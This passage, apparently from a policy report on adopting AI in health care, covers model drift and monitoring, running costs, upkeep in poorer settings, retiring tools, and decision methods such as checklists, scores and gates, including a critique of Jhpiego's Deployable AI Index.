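The half-time engineer is easy to cut because the tool will keep producing results, and seem to work, without one. The danger is drift, a change in a model's performance over time as patients, practice or data recording change. At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, a model estimates cancer patients' risk of dying and prompts doctors to discuss patients' wishes for care. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that a routine check found the model had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic.

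Performance can also fall because someone changes the tool. UW Health in Wisconsin uses AI to draft consultation notes. After a change to a template, diagnostic coding accuracy in the notes fell from 79% to 35%, according to Wang and Wang. Staff noticed because they reviewed the system's dashboards every week. They then had to redesign the template and retrain some of the users, so the hospital needed staff time for repairs as well as monitoring.

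Some monitoring requires few resources. An analyst can count how many patients the tool flags each week, how often information is missing and how often staff follow the advice. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but a model can get worse while all three stay the same. Measuring accuracy requires labelled cases, meaning recent patients whose true outcome is known.

Suppose a model found 90% of cases when the hospital first tested it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in that rate to 80%, the hospital needs about 85 new patients with the disease. If 2% of patients have it, staff must check whether each of about 4,250 patients had the disease, including those the model did not flag. At three minutes per record, that would take over 200 hours. A hospital with ten cases a month would need more than eight months to collect 85, and during that time the model would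 be missing twice as many cases as before.

Linked records can automate much of this, but many hospitals don't have them. In England, Ramsay and colleagues found that matching a suspicious X-ray to the later CT scan could be difficult, and that checking whether the patient had cancer required a link to a separate register. Nuffield Trust's interview describes many trusts as poorly equipped to monitor the software's impact, and NHS England does not seem to have considered this when it chose which sites to fund.

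Responsibility can be unclear even where the data exist. Wang and Wang cite interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum" around monitoring and maintenance. A hospital can avoid this by naming one clinical and one technical owner before launch, giving them paid hours for the work and authority to switch the tool off. Without an owner, a tool that once found 88 of every 100 TB cases could start finding only 70, and the hospital might not notice until the patients it missed returned months later, much sicker.

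### Cheaper computing and dearer people

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the handover tool's fees fell at that rate, the hospital would pay about $32,500 over five years instead of $150,000. The hospital's total cost would fall by only 17%, from $700,000 to $582,500.

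The hospital may not even save that much. A supplier may not lower its price when its costs fall, and the hospital may choose a better model instead of a cheaper one. Switching to a cheaper model also requires new testing. Bills can be hard to compare because suppliers define their own units. Many charge by the token, a fragment of text, but they divide text differently. Natarajan and colleagues report that one OpenAI system split a Spanish text into 1.57 times as many tokens as the English version, and another into 1.33 times as many. A supplier that charges $0.25 per session may count one hospital stay as several sessions.

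Staff can reduce the bill with some engineering. In one study, putting 50 questions about a patient's notes into a single request cost up to 17 times less than sending each one separately. But someone has to make the change and check that the answers are still right.

AI may eventually reduce the engineering costs too. In the five-year sum, integration and the engineer together cost $450,000. If coding tools halved that work, the hospital would save $225,000, nearly twice as much as it would from cheaper computing. Faster coding might not save much time, though. In the English rollout, it would not have helped a network waiting for a safety committee to meet or for nurses and radiographers to attend training.

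### Where power, connections and referral are scarce

In a poor country, keeping AI software running may cost a clinic much more than buying it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Alami, Rivard and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that 70% to 90% of the medical equipment donated to low- and middle-income countries fails or does not work as expected. The causes include broken fuses, flat batteries, missing spare parts and a lack of manuals or training. These estimates cover medical equipment in general, but AI software also needs a working device to run on and often depends on other equipment, such as an X-ray machine.

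Early failure raises the annual cost of equipment. The Indian TB study spread the price of equipment over at most five years. A machine that costs $50,000 and lasts five years costs $10,000 a year, but if it breaks after two years and nobody can repair it, it costs $25,000 a year. The budget should therefore include a battery or generator, spare parts and a technician who can reach the clinic.

Susanto and colleagues recommend delivering AI on phones, which many health workers already own, and designing it to work offline. The phones still need charging, replacing and occasional updates. If staff use their own phones, the clinic should pay for the data and protect any patient details on them. Susanto and colleagues also say clinicians' time may be the scarcest resource in these settings. A tool that adds two minutes to each of 60 consultations takes two hours from a clinician's day, so a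 pilot should measure the length of whole consultations as well as the software's response time.

Referrals also require resources. If a program that screens villagers for eye disease finds 200 people a year who need hospital care, and each return journey costs $15, the program needs 200 appointments and $3,000 for transport each year. Alami and colleagues warn that a diagnosis without follow-up can leave people worse off, for instance by exposing them to stigma.

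Donors often fund programmes for a single disease, and each may bring its own software. A clinic can then end up with three devices, each with a separate login, and no money to maintain them. Before accepting a donation, a ministry should ask who will pay in the third year and enter the amount in its own budget. The Ugandan X-ray scheme relies on patients' fees for its continuing costs.

Paying for upkeep is a problem in richer countries too. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health* (OECD, 2026) found that OECD countries use only 10% of medical imaging applications on a national scale. The OECD also warns that less affluent institutions lack the people, data and infrastructure to sustain AI.

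### Retiring a tool

A tool can be retired even if it works. One English trust had to stop using its chest-imaging software because the supplier went bankrupt. In South-East Asia, a government hospital launched an information chatbot for its staff in December 2023 and closed it in February 2025. Departments had kept its content up to date on top of their other work, and the hospital had paid for licences, secure hosting and support. But few people used it and other systems did similar things, so the hospital reviewed the chatbot's costs and benefits and moved users to its existing systems. Wang and Wang found no other permanent retirement as well documented among the administrative tools they reviewed, and even that account leaves out the cost of closing the chatbot.

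The chatbot was easy to replace because its replacements were already running. A hospital that will depend on a tool needs to decide before launch what staff would use if the tool became unavailable, such as the old paper form, a points score or another supplier's product. Natarajan and colleagues advise designing the workflow so that the hospital can switch to a comparable tool without rebuilding everything around it. The contract should also require notice before the supplier withdraws the product, though a bankrupt supplier may not be able to give it.

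The hospital should keep any output that influenced a patient's care in the patient's record, along with the version of the tool, so that a later doctor or investigator can understand the decision. The supplier should return or delete its copies of patients' data and confirm this in writing. Deleting the data will not remove what a model has already learned from it, so before signing the contract, the hospital needs to settle whether the supplier may train models on the data. The hospital should also keep its own test cases, which it can use to judge a replacement.

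Staff may no longer be able to do the task unaided. Alami and colleagues warn that dependence on AI could erode clinical skills. The English chest-imaging programme had a partial safeguard, because readers had to complete their own assessment before looking at the software's, but the handover tool has none. With 100 new nurses joining each year after the first, by the end of year five up to 400 of the hospital's 600 nurses would never have written a handover note there without the tool. One hour of retraining for each of them would use up the $20,000 set aside for retiring the tool. The hospital could instead have each ward work without the tool for one shift a month, which would keep nurses in practice and prepare them for system failures.

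## From answers to a decision: checklists, scores and gates

The answers to questions about the problem, the alternatives, the data, bias and costs will seldom all favour or all oppose using AI. Suppose an HIV clinic has ten years of clean records, a model that accurately predicts missed visits and five years of funding, but nobody free to phone the patients the model flags. Whether the clinic should go ahead depends on how its managers combine one very bad answer with several good ones.

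Assessors can discuss the answers and reach a decision without a fixed rule. They can rate each answer and combine the ratings into a score, in which strengths offset weaknesses. Or they can set gates, which are minimum conditions a project must meet to go ahead, whatever its other strengths.

Suppose the clinic rates itself 5 out of 5 for records, accuracy and money, but 1 for staff, while another clinic rates itself 3.5 for all four.

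| Rule | Clinic with nobody to phone | Clinic with middling ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four ratings | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the four, then take the fourth root) | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Gate: at least 2 for every item | Stops | Continues |

The clinic that can't help anyone ranks ahead on the average and slightly behind on the geometric mean. Only the gate rules it out, which is the right result because the model can't help patients if nobody phones them. A discussion might lead to the same verdict if someone present knew about the staffing and felt free to mention it.

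Gates also have a weakness, because each one added makes it more likely that a good project will be wrongly rejected. If assessors judge a good project correctly 90% of the time at each gate, and their mistakes are unrelated, the project will pass four gates 66% of the time but ten gates only 35% of the time. A team should therefore use gates only for conditions that would make the project useless or harmful if they were not met.

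### Question lists that leave the verdict open

Most published tools for judging health AI are lists of questions that leave users to combine the answers through discussion. A 2021 checklist gives clinicians ten questions to ask anyone promoting an algorithm. They cover its purpose, the quality and quantity of its training data, its accuracy, whether it works in new places, whether clinicians can understand its output, how it fits their work, whether it has improved patients' health, what harm it could do, and what ethical or legal problems it raises.

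The checklist's developers tried it on studies that compared imaging software with experts and found shortcomings under almost every question. A clinician with that result would know the evidence was weak, but not which weaknesses were serious enough to rule out a purchase. The checklist also has no question about price.

Jacob (2025), in *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*, merged the criteria from 44 publications into 28, in seven groups that run from integration with existing systems to scale and impact. Jacob deliberately treats all 28 as equally important and leaves the ranking to a later panel of experts. Until then, a hospital that turned the list into a score would give a tool's carbon footprint, mentioned in one of the 44 publications, the same weight as patient safety, mentioned in 26. If the hospital made every criterion a gate, a good project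 would pass all 28 about one time in 20, under the assumptions above.

Nearly all of these questions are about the tool, so they suit a hospital that already has a product in mind. *Asking What Matters* (Khokhar and Mateen, 2026) starts with the problem, then covers the data, then the technology, followed by implementation, governance and economics. The guide is a joint project of PATH and K4DD, a programme at the Institute of Development Studies. It is for advisers who have to decide whether to fund or procure a tool, and its order gives them a chance to drop an idea before they look at a supplier's accuracy figures.

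*Should we adopt this AI?* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the Asian Development Bank (ADB), comes closest to an appropriateness assessment. Groups discuss benefit, risk and cost, including what patients would have without the AI, whether a lower-technology option could meet the same need, and what would lose funding if the money went to AI. Each group then decides whether to proceed, proceed with conditions, pause or discontinue.

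No rule connects the answers to the verdicts, and none of the verdicts is to use the simpler option, even if the group has just agreed that one exists. The slides also mistakenly repeat the questions about current practice under "severity of potential harm" and put the questions about severity under "likelihood of error". A group that works down the list will therefore discuss how bad a mistake could be, but not how often the tool makes one.

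### How the Deployable AI Index works

Jhpiego's *The Deployable AI Index* (2026) goes to the other extreme and produces a single number between 0 and 1. Jhpiego is a global health non-profit affiliated with Johns Hopkins University. It wants to tell ministries, funders and suppliers whether to deploy a system now and, if not, what to improve first. The formula is

index = (core readiness × safety × economics) / friction.

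Assessors rate most of the ingredients from 1 to 5, then subtract 1 and divide by 4, so a rating of 3 becomes 0.5.

- Core readiness is the geometric mean of purpose, people, process (how well staff have organised and documented their work) and performance.
- Safety is the lower of two ratings, one for security and privacy and one for reliability.
- Economics is the reasonable cost divided by the actual cost, up to a maximum of 1, multiplied by a rating for how secure the funding is.
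- Friction measures how hard the system is to introduce, from 1 (no extra difficulty) to 2.

In Jhpiego's example, a 200-bed district hospital wants software to read 5,000 chest X-rays a year for TB. The software performs well and the district's medical officer supports it. But 70% of the steps from X-ray to diagnosis are informal or on paper, and the money comes from a three-year grant.

| Part | Ratings and costs | Value |
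|---|---|---|
| Core readiness | Purpose 4, people 3, process 2, performance 4 | ⁴√(0.75 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.515 |
| Safety | Security 3, reliability 3 | 0.50 |
| Economics | $35,933 a year against a reasonable $9,000; funding 3 | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 |
| Friction | Workflow 4, integration 4 (higher is worse) | 1.75 |

The index is therefore

(0.515 × 0.50 × 0.125) / 1.75 = 0.018.

### Testing the index on its own example

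Jhpiego calls this hospital "pilot-ready", but its score is less than a tenth of the 0.25 that the index's own scale requires for small pilots. The scale requires 0.50 for a limited rollout and 0.75 for full use. A later passage treats scores of 0.15 to 0.22 as ready for a pilot, but the hospital's score is below that range too.

Expensive software is only part of the reason. If the economics value were a perfect 1, the score would rise to

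(0.515 × 0.50 × 1) / 1.75 = 0.147,

which is also below 0.25. The scale seems to suit an average better than a product, because multiplying fractions makes them smaller. A project with 4 out of 5 for every strength, a reasonable cost and only 2 out of 5 for each kind of difficulty would score 0.34, too little for a limited rollout. To reach 0.75 with no friction at all, it would need about 4.6 out of 5 throughout.

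The gates are inconsistent too. In one passage, a process rating of 2.2 blocks deployment because a pilot requires 2.5, but in the worked example the project goes ahead with a rating of 2.0. Under the instructions, the index falls to 0 if any part of core readiness is below its threshold, but another passage applies this rule only to safety. Two careful assessors using the same document could therefore disagree about this hospital, with one approving a pilot and the other giving it an index of 0.

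Other gates are implicit in the scoring formula. A rating of 1 becomes 0 after the conversion, and a single 0 in the top line makes the whole index 0. Jhpiego illustrates the value of balance with a system that has three ratings of 5 and one of 1. It reports the system's core readiness as 0.415, but the published formula gives 0.

Even a consistent version of the score would depend heavily on what the user judges to be a reasonable cost. The hospital's figure of $9,000 is 5% of its TB budget, but Jhpiego allows 10–15% for high-priority projects. At 15%, the same hospital with the same software would score 0.055, three times its score at 5%.

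The performance rating raises a different problem, because it is unclear what sensitivity the software needs. Jhpiego reports that a local pilot with 200 patients found a sensitivity of 88%, above the 85% that it says WHO guidelines require for TB screening, but it doesn't name the guideline. WHO's 2014 target for a TB triage test was at least 90%, which this software would miss. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) replaced the 2014 targets for screening with separate ones for three types of test. Dark Daily describes one type as a single step before diagnostic testing and another as part of a two-step process, so the right figure depends on how the hospital would use the X-rays. The profiles are also meant as aims for manufacturers rather than minimum standards for hospitals.

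In any case, 200 patients are too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from one of 90%. Even if 100 of them had TB, a measured sensitivity of 88% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 93%, which includes both values.

### What the score leaves out

The most serious gap is the lack of any comparison with other methods. Jhpiego's definition of purpose requires a problem that other methods can't address as effectively, but neither the evidence it suggests for the purpose rating nor the rating in the example includes such a comparison. The hospital gets a 4 for matching the national TB plan, having clear targets and having a sponsor.

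The index doesn't include the expected benefit either. The hospital diagnoses about 600 people with TB a year and wants to raise that by 20%, or 120 people. TB affects 295 in every 100,000 people in its district. If the 5,000 people X-rayed were typical of the district, about 15 would have TB and the software would flag 13 of them. To find 120, the hospital would have to X-ray groups in which TB is about nine times as common as in the district, and all 120 would have to be people its doctors would otherwise have missed. It might do this by concentrating on patients with a cough or the families of people with TB, but an assessor should know the plan before giving purpose a 4.

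The chain that estimates prevented hospital admissions also uses multiplication, but its starting figure and its result are both numbers of people. Jhpiego multiplies opinions, so its result of 0.018 doesn't correspond to a number of patients, a dollar amount or a probability of success.

Jhpiego acknowledges many of the index's limits itself. It calls the index a "structured heuristic pending empirical validation", and it wants researchers to test whether systems with low scores fail more often and whether all eight factors matter equally. It concedes that ratings from 1 to 5 are partly subjective, that the factors overlap and that multiplication magnifies errors. For example, rating all three parts of the top line 10% too low makes the result 27% too low. The index also leaves out political opposition, regulatory approval and fairness, and a funding cut or an epidemic can suddenly make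 a score out of date.

The document is more useful for identifying weaknesses. It finds that the hospital's paper-based process is the weakest part of core readiness and recommends starting there. That is good advice, and may be better than Jhpiego intends, because getting X-ray and sputum results to doctors faster could shorten the 21-day delay for all 600 patients, with or without software.

### The missing tool for assessing need

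Other frameworks also treat the question of need only briefly. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 frameworks for governing AI in health systems, from WHO's international guidance to the procedures of single hospitals. Fourteen call for identifying the need or problem that the AI should address, but none provides a tool or guidelines for doing so.

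The reviewers also rated how well each framework covered its practical use, including the resources required, the likely obstacles and whether it would work elsewhere. Seventeen of the 19 scored 3 or lower on a scale from 1 to 7. WHO's 2024 guidance had the highest overall quality score, 77%, but scored only 2 on practical use. The ratings reflect only what the documents contain, so a hospital may have worked out the practical side without writing it down, and a framework with a good rating could still fail in use.

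These results help explain why so many lists don't lead to a decision. A committee with members from ten organisations can easily agree on an instruction to "identify the need", but agreeing on which answer should end a project is harder, because one of those organisations may be running a project that would have to end.

### A few gates, then a comparison

The NetHope framework has no stopping rule, and a score such as Jhpiego's can hide a fatal weakness among strengths. An assessor can avoid both problems with a short set of gates, followed by a comparison of whatever survives. The earlier parts of an assessment suggest four:

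| Gate | The project passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Named staff have the time and means to act on the output, and there is evidence that acting helps | Pay for the missing action first, or leave things as they are |
| Checking | The team may lawfully use the data and can compare the tool's answers with the truth for local patients | Fix the data or the permissions first |
| Harm | No group would end up with worse care than now, or the team can repair or restrict the tool | Refuse |
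| Upkeep | Someone owns the tool and a budget covers its planned life, including retirement | Decline, or run a trial with a fixed end |

The third column matters as much as the second, because a clinic that knows why it failed a gate can work on the problem, which a bare "no" would not identify. The clinic with nobody to phone its patients would fail the gate for action, and its next step would be to hire a counsellor.

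A project that passes all four gates is possible, but the tool must still do more good than any other use of the money. To judge that, the assessor needs an estimate in patients, cases or hours rather than a rating. Stanford's team prepares such estimates before its committee decides. If one option is clearly better on the estimate, the assessor can choose it, but if the estimate is too uncertain to tell, a trial may be worth its cost.

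Jhpiego's hospital example doesn't include enough information to apply the first gate. Its software, like that in the earlier screening example, would raise more than 800 false alarms per 5,000 people, and each would need a further test. The costs Jhpiego lists include licences, cloud computing, training and IT support, but not sputum tests. The assessor would learn more by calling the laboratory about these tests than by calculating the index to another decimal place.

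Scores are useful for screening proposals. A ministry with 60 proposals and time to study ten can use rough ratings to choose the ten. A mistake at that stage is less serious because the ministry can return to a proposal later. It should still look separately at any proposal with one terrible rating and several excellent ones.

Jhpiego suggests rating uncertain factors as a range, such as 2.3 to 2.8. The project passes if the whole range is above the gate and fails if it is all below. If the gate falls inside the range, the team should collect more evidence before deciding. This is one of the best ideas in the document because it stops committee members from arguing over whether something deserves a 2.4 or a 2.6 and shows them what they need to find out.

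### Is "whether" still a question?

Some advisers think much of this effort addresses a question that is already settled. In *Where Do I Start?*, written for the Tony Blair Institute, which has worked on health projects with governments in 26 countries, Harvard, McLauchlan and colleagues (2026) conclude that "the question is no longer whether to use AI in health, but how". They argue that governments already use AI to track disease, patients already use it for self-care, and ministers face rising demand with too few staff. A minister who is still debating whether to use AI leaves the choice of tools to vendors.

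The institute offers ministers a classification of AI into six areas and 23 smaller categories, from medical imaging to billing. In Rwanda, it helped the health ministry list its main problems, match them to these categories, and then judge possible projects by feasibility, impact, scalability and fit with the national health plan. This work led to the country's first national policy on AI in health.

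Matching problems to a list of AI uses leaves out solutions that don't use AI. One of Rwanda's problems was a shortage of specialists, for which the list includes software to read scans and support clinical decisions. It doesn't include training more specialists or paying them enough to stay, so a ministry could follow every step and never compare the software with either option.

Tony Senanayake, writing in a personal capacity, raises the same concern on a larger scale. In *Algorithms and Authority*, Senanayake (2026) argues that AI has come to dominate thinking in global health, while debates about inequality, the social causes of illness and the building of health systems have lost institutional support. This is an opinion, offered without figures, but no assessment of a single tool would detect the risk it describes, since each tool might look reasonable while the range of topics under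 discussion shrinks.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is specific. The institute is right that nobody can now decide whether a national health system will contain AI. But a district can still decide whether to buy X-ray software this year or a second machine for testing sputum. Harvard and colleagues partly accept this, since they tell leaders to choose uses deliberately, to decide which are "genuinely worth backing" and to apply stronger safeguards where the stakes are higher. A government can follow that advice only if it is willing to conclude that some uses are not worth backing.

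### Delay, trials and money already spent

The best argument against a long assessment is that people suffer while it goes on. The development blog ICTworks cites an estimate that inadequate access to good care causes 8.6 million deaths a year in 137 low- and middle-income countries, and argues that refusing to use AI there is also an ethical problem. But it also complains that "people are dying" has become an excuse for expanding tools that don't merit it.

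A rough calculation shows when speed is worth the risk. Suppose a ministry is considering TB software for all its clinics over the next five years. If the software is better than current practice, it will find 40 more cases a year. If it is worse, it will cost the equivalent of 30 cases a year, because it takes money and staff from something more useful. The ministry can introduce it everywhere at once, or try it for a year in a tenth of the clinics and expand only if it proves better. The table gives the expected net gain in cases, ignoring the cost of the trial and assuming that a year is long enough to learn the truth:

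| Chance that the software is better | Everywhere now, kept for five years regardless | Trial first, then everywhere if better | Everywhere now, dropped after a year if worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −45 | 47 | 39 |
| 50% | 25 | 81 | 85 |
| 90% | 165 | 147 | 177 |

If the ministry would keep the software whatever happened, it should skip the trial only when it is more than 80% sure that the software is better. That threshold falls to 43% if the ministry would really drop a bad tool after a year. Urgency is therefore a much stronger reason to skip a trial when an organisation reliably drops bad tools.

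Few organisations can count on being that good. Once every clinic has the software, there are none left to compare it with, so the ministry may never learn if the software made things worse. By then the ministry has also signed contracts, trained staff and announced a success. The money it can no longer recover is a sunk cost, which a rational manager would ignore when deciding whether to continue, but people often treat it as a reason to spend more.

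After two years, the $410,000 the hospital has spent on the nurses' handover tool is a sunk cost and should not affect the decision to keep or retire it. Keeping the tool for the remaining three years would cost $290,000, while retiring it would cost $20,000. The hospital should therefore ask whether those three years of use are worth the difference of $270,000, or $90,000 a year.

This reasoning can also favour keeping a tool that the hospital should never have bought. Over its whole life the tool costs $140,000 a year. If it saves nurses time worth $110,000 a year, buying it was a mistake, but keeping it after the second year is sensible. A supplier who pays for the installation and the first two years can therefore make continuing the better choice for the hospital. A hospital should compare a free pilot with the alternatives before the pilot starts, using the costs it will face once the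 pilot ends.

Cheap trials are still the best answer to the problem of delay, as long as they can end in the tool being rejected. Jhpiego cites research from MIT that 90–95% of AI pilots never reach routine use, and calls this a crisis. Some of this is surely waste, but a pilot that leads a hospital to reject a poor tool has succeeded, and it would be more worrying if every pilot expanded. Jhpiego's index discourages trials of this kind, because a project with money only for a pilot gets the lowest rating for funding, which reduces its whole score to 0.

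Before a trial starts, the team should write down what it will measure, how large a difference would justify expansion, and the date the tool will be switched off unless someone decides to keep it. Without such a date, a tool usually stays on until someone decides to remove it. The trial also has to be large enough to detect the difference, which rules out small pilots for rare outcomes, as treatment failures in the Penda trial showed. The team may have to measure a more common outcome instead, such as whether patients with flagged X-rays had a sputum test within a week.

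### Who should decide

All 19 frameworks that Alami and colleagues reviewed recommend that a group from several professions govern AI. The frameworks differ so much on the group's members and duties that the reviewers couldn't combine the advice. The gates suggest who has to be included. The manager of the staff who would act on the output can assess the first gate, someone who knows the local records the second, patients or their representatives the third, and whoever holds the budget the fourth. Jacob warns that many assessors lack the training for the task, so the group also needs someone who can read a validation study.

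Suppliers should answer questions, hand over evidence and correct factual errors. They should not rate their own product, choose the comparator, or be present when the group decides. Jhpiego invites suppliers to assess themselves with its index and use the result to show prospective clients that their systems are ready. Self-assessment is harmless as a way for a company to find its own weaknesses, but a buyer should give the score no more weight than marketing material, because changing one assumption about reasonable cost can shift it so much.

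People who would be embarrassed by a decision against the project are harder to exclude from the assessment, because they are often the only ones who understand it. A hospital can let its AI enthusiast present the case and leave the decision to others. Members of an AI committee could also rate the project privately before meeting, as RAND panels do, so that a junior nurse gives a rating before hearing the medical director's view.

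A small clinic can't assemble such a group for every purchase, or judge evidence that takes a statistician months to check, but it can use evaluations done by others. In England's AI in Health and Care Award, independent evaluators studied 13 technologies in real use, and NHS England intended the results to inform local buyers as well as national bodies such as NICE. A clinic could rely on such a study for evidence of the tool's accuracy and focus on questions only it can answer, such as who will act when the tool flags a patient on a Friday afternoon.

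The effort put into an assessment should also match the risk. One hospital framework in the review by Alami and colleagues sorts algorithms by risk, with outcomes ranging from a full committee evaluation to no further review. A program that drafts staff rotas for a manager to check might need only a short conversation about cost and privacy, while one that decides which patients see a specialist should have to pass every gate.

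### When to decide again

A verdict depends on facts that change, so it should include a date. Jhpiego recommends using data no more than 12 months old for performance, reliability and costs, and no more than 24 months old for purpose and documented procedures. These limits are reasonable for a routine check, though no particular evidence supports them. New software versions and changes in treatment rules should prompt an immediate reassessment, and so should some events outside the tool, such as losing a grant or filling a radiologist post that had been empty for years.

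Organisations should also review their decisions to reject a tool, but few schedule these reviews. The timing depends on which gate the tool failed. If a language model made too many mistakes in Kinyarwanda, the clinic should rerun its test cases on a newer model within months, because models improve quickly. If the price was too high, the clinic should review the decision when the price falls. If the clinic had nobody to phone its patients, a better model wouldn't solve the problem, so the review can wait until the clinic hires someone.
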